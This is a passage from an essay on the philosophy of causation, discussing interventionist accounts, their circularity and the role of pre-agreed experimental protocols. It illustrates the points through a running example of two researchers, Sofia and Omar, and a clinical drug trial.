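One response is to start from human action. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that people know from childhood what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, without needing a general concept of cause. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why this isn't enough. An experimenter can freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, and the needle will still predict storms without causing them. An experimenter can also freely give patients a drug that helps them only because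 they expect it to.

To exclude such cases, we have to require that the action affects the outcome only through the variable in question, which is itself a causal requirement. Woodward accepts that his theory therefore can't define causation in non-causal terms. He argues that it can still be illuminating, because it connects causal claims with experiments and with other causal claims. According to Strandin, many critics consider the circularity fatal. Strandin proposes restating the theory so that nobody can mistake it for a definition, while keeping what makes it useful. Dawid likewise treats manipulation as an undefined starting point that people understand well enough in practice.

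This is a good answer to the question of what "cause" means, but it doesn't excuse Sofia. A researcher can use some causal knowledge to test other causal claims. For example, the clinic's researchers need to know that a coin flip can affect the severity of a patient's illness only through the drug. They can know this without knowing whether the drug affects severity. Sofia's only reason for thinking that Omar had acted on A in attempt 2 was that A had changed, and whether A would change was what the test was meant to find out.

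### Fixing the interpretation before the data arrive

In practice, researchers usually decide what counts as an intervention before they see the results. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that experimental protocols, background knowledge and scientific conventions largely determine this decision. If both modellers sign a protocol saying that assigning the drug by coin flip is an intervention on the drug, the believer in the reversed graph has to predict 58% and 62%, and can't decide afterwards that the researchers intervened on severity. The light tunnel's builders also fixed the details of each trial in advance.

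This is consistent with the impossibility result, because using a protocol means dropping D1. An action counts as an intervention on severity only if it is on the protocol's list, even if its results look like those of an intervention.

A protocol also separates Sofia's good objection from her bad one. She was right to reject attempt 1, because B wasn't 5, so Omar hadn't done what they had agreed. Checking whether the patients in a trial took their tablets is legitimate for the same reason. Her objection to attempt 2 could also have been legitimate if she had asked Omar what he did and learned that he had turned a second knob wired to A.

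Protocols can still be wrong about what an action does. If a prediction fails, the graph may be wrong, or the action may have had an unknown effect. Researchers can then set the same variable by other methods, such as the second Mek inhibitor. If several unrelated methods give the same result, the case against the graph is much stronger, though it still depends on what people know about the methods.

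The reply from practice is weakest where researchers have little experience of what their actions change. Biologists inferred some of the reagents' targets from the same data they used to draw the graph, so they had no independent description of the experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues see a similar problem in attempts to make a language model more honest, because researchers have no shared sense of whether two training methods count as the same intervention.
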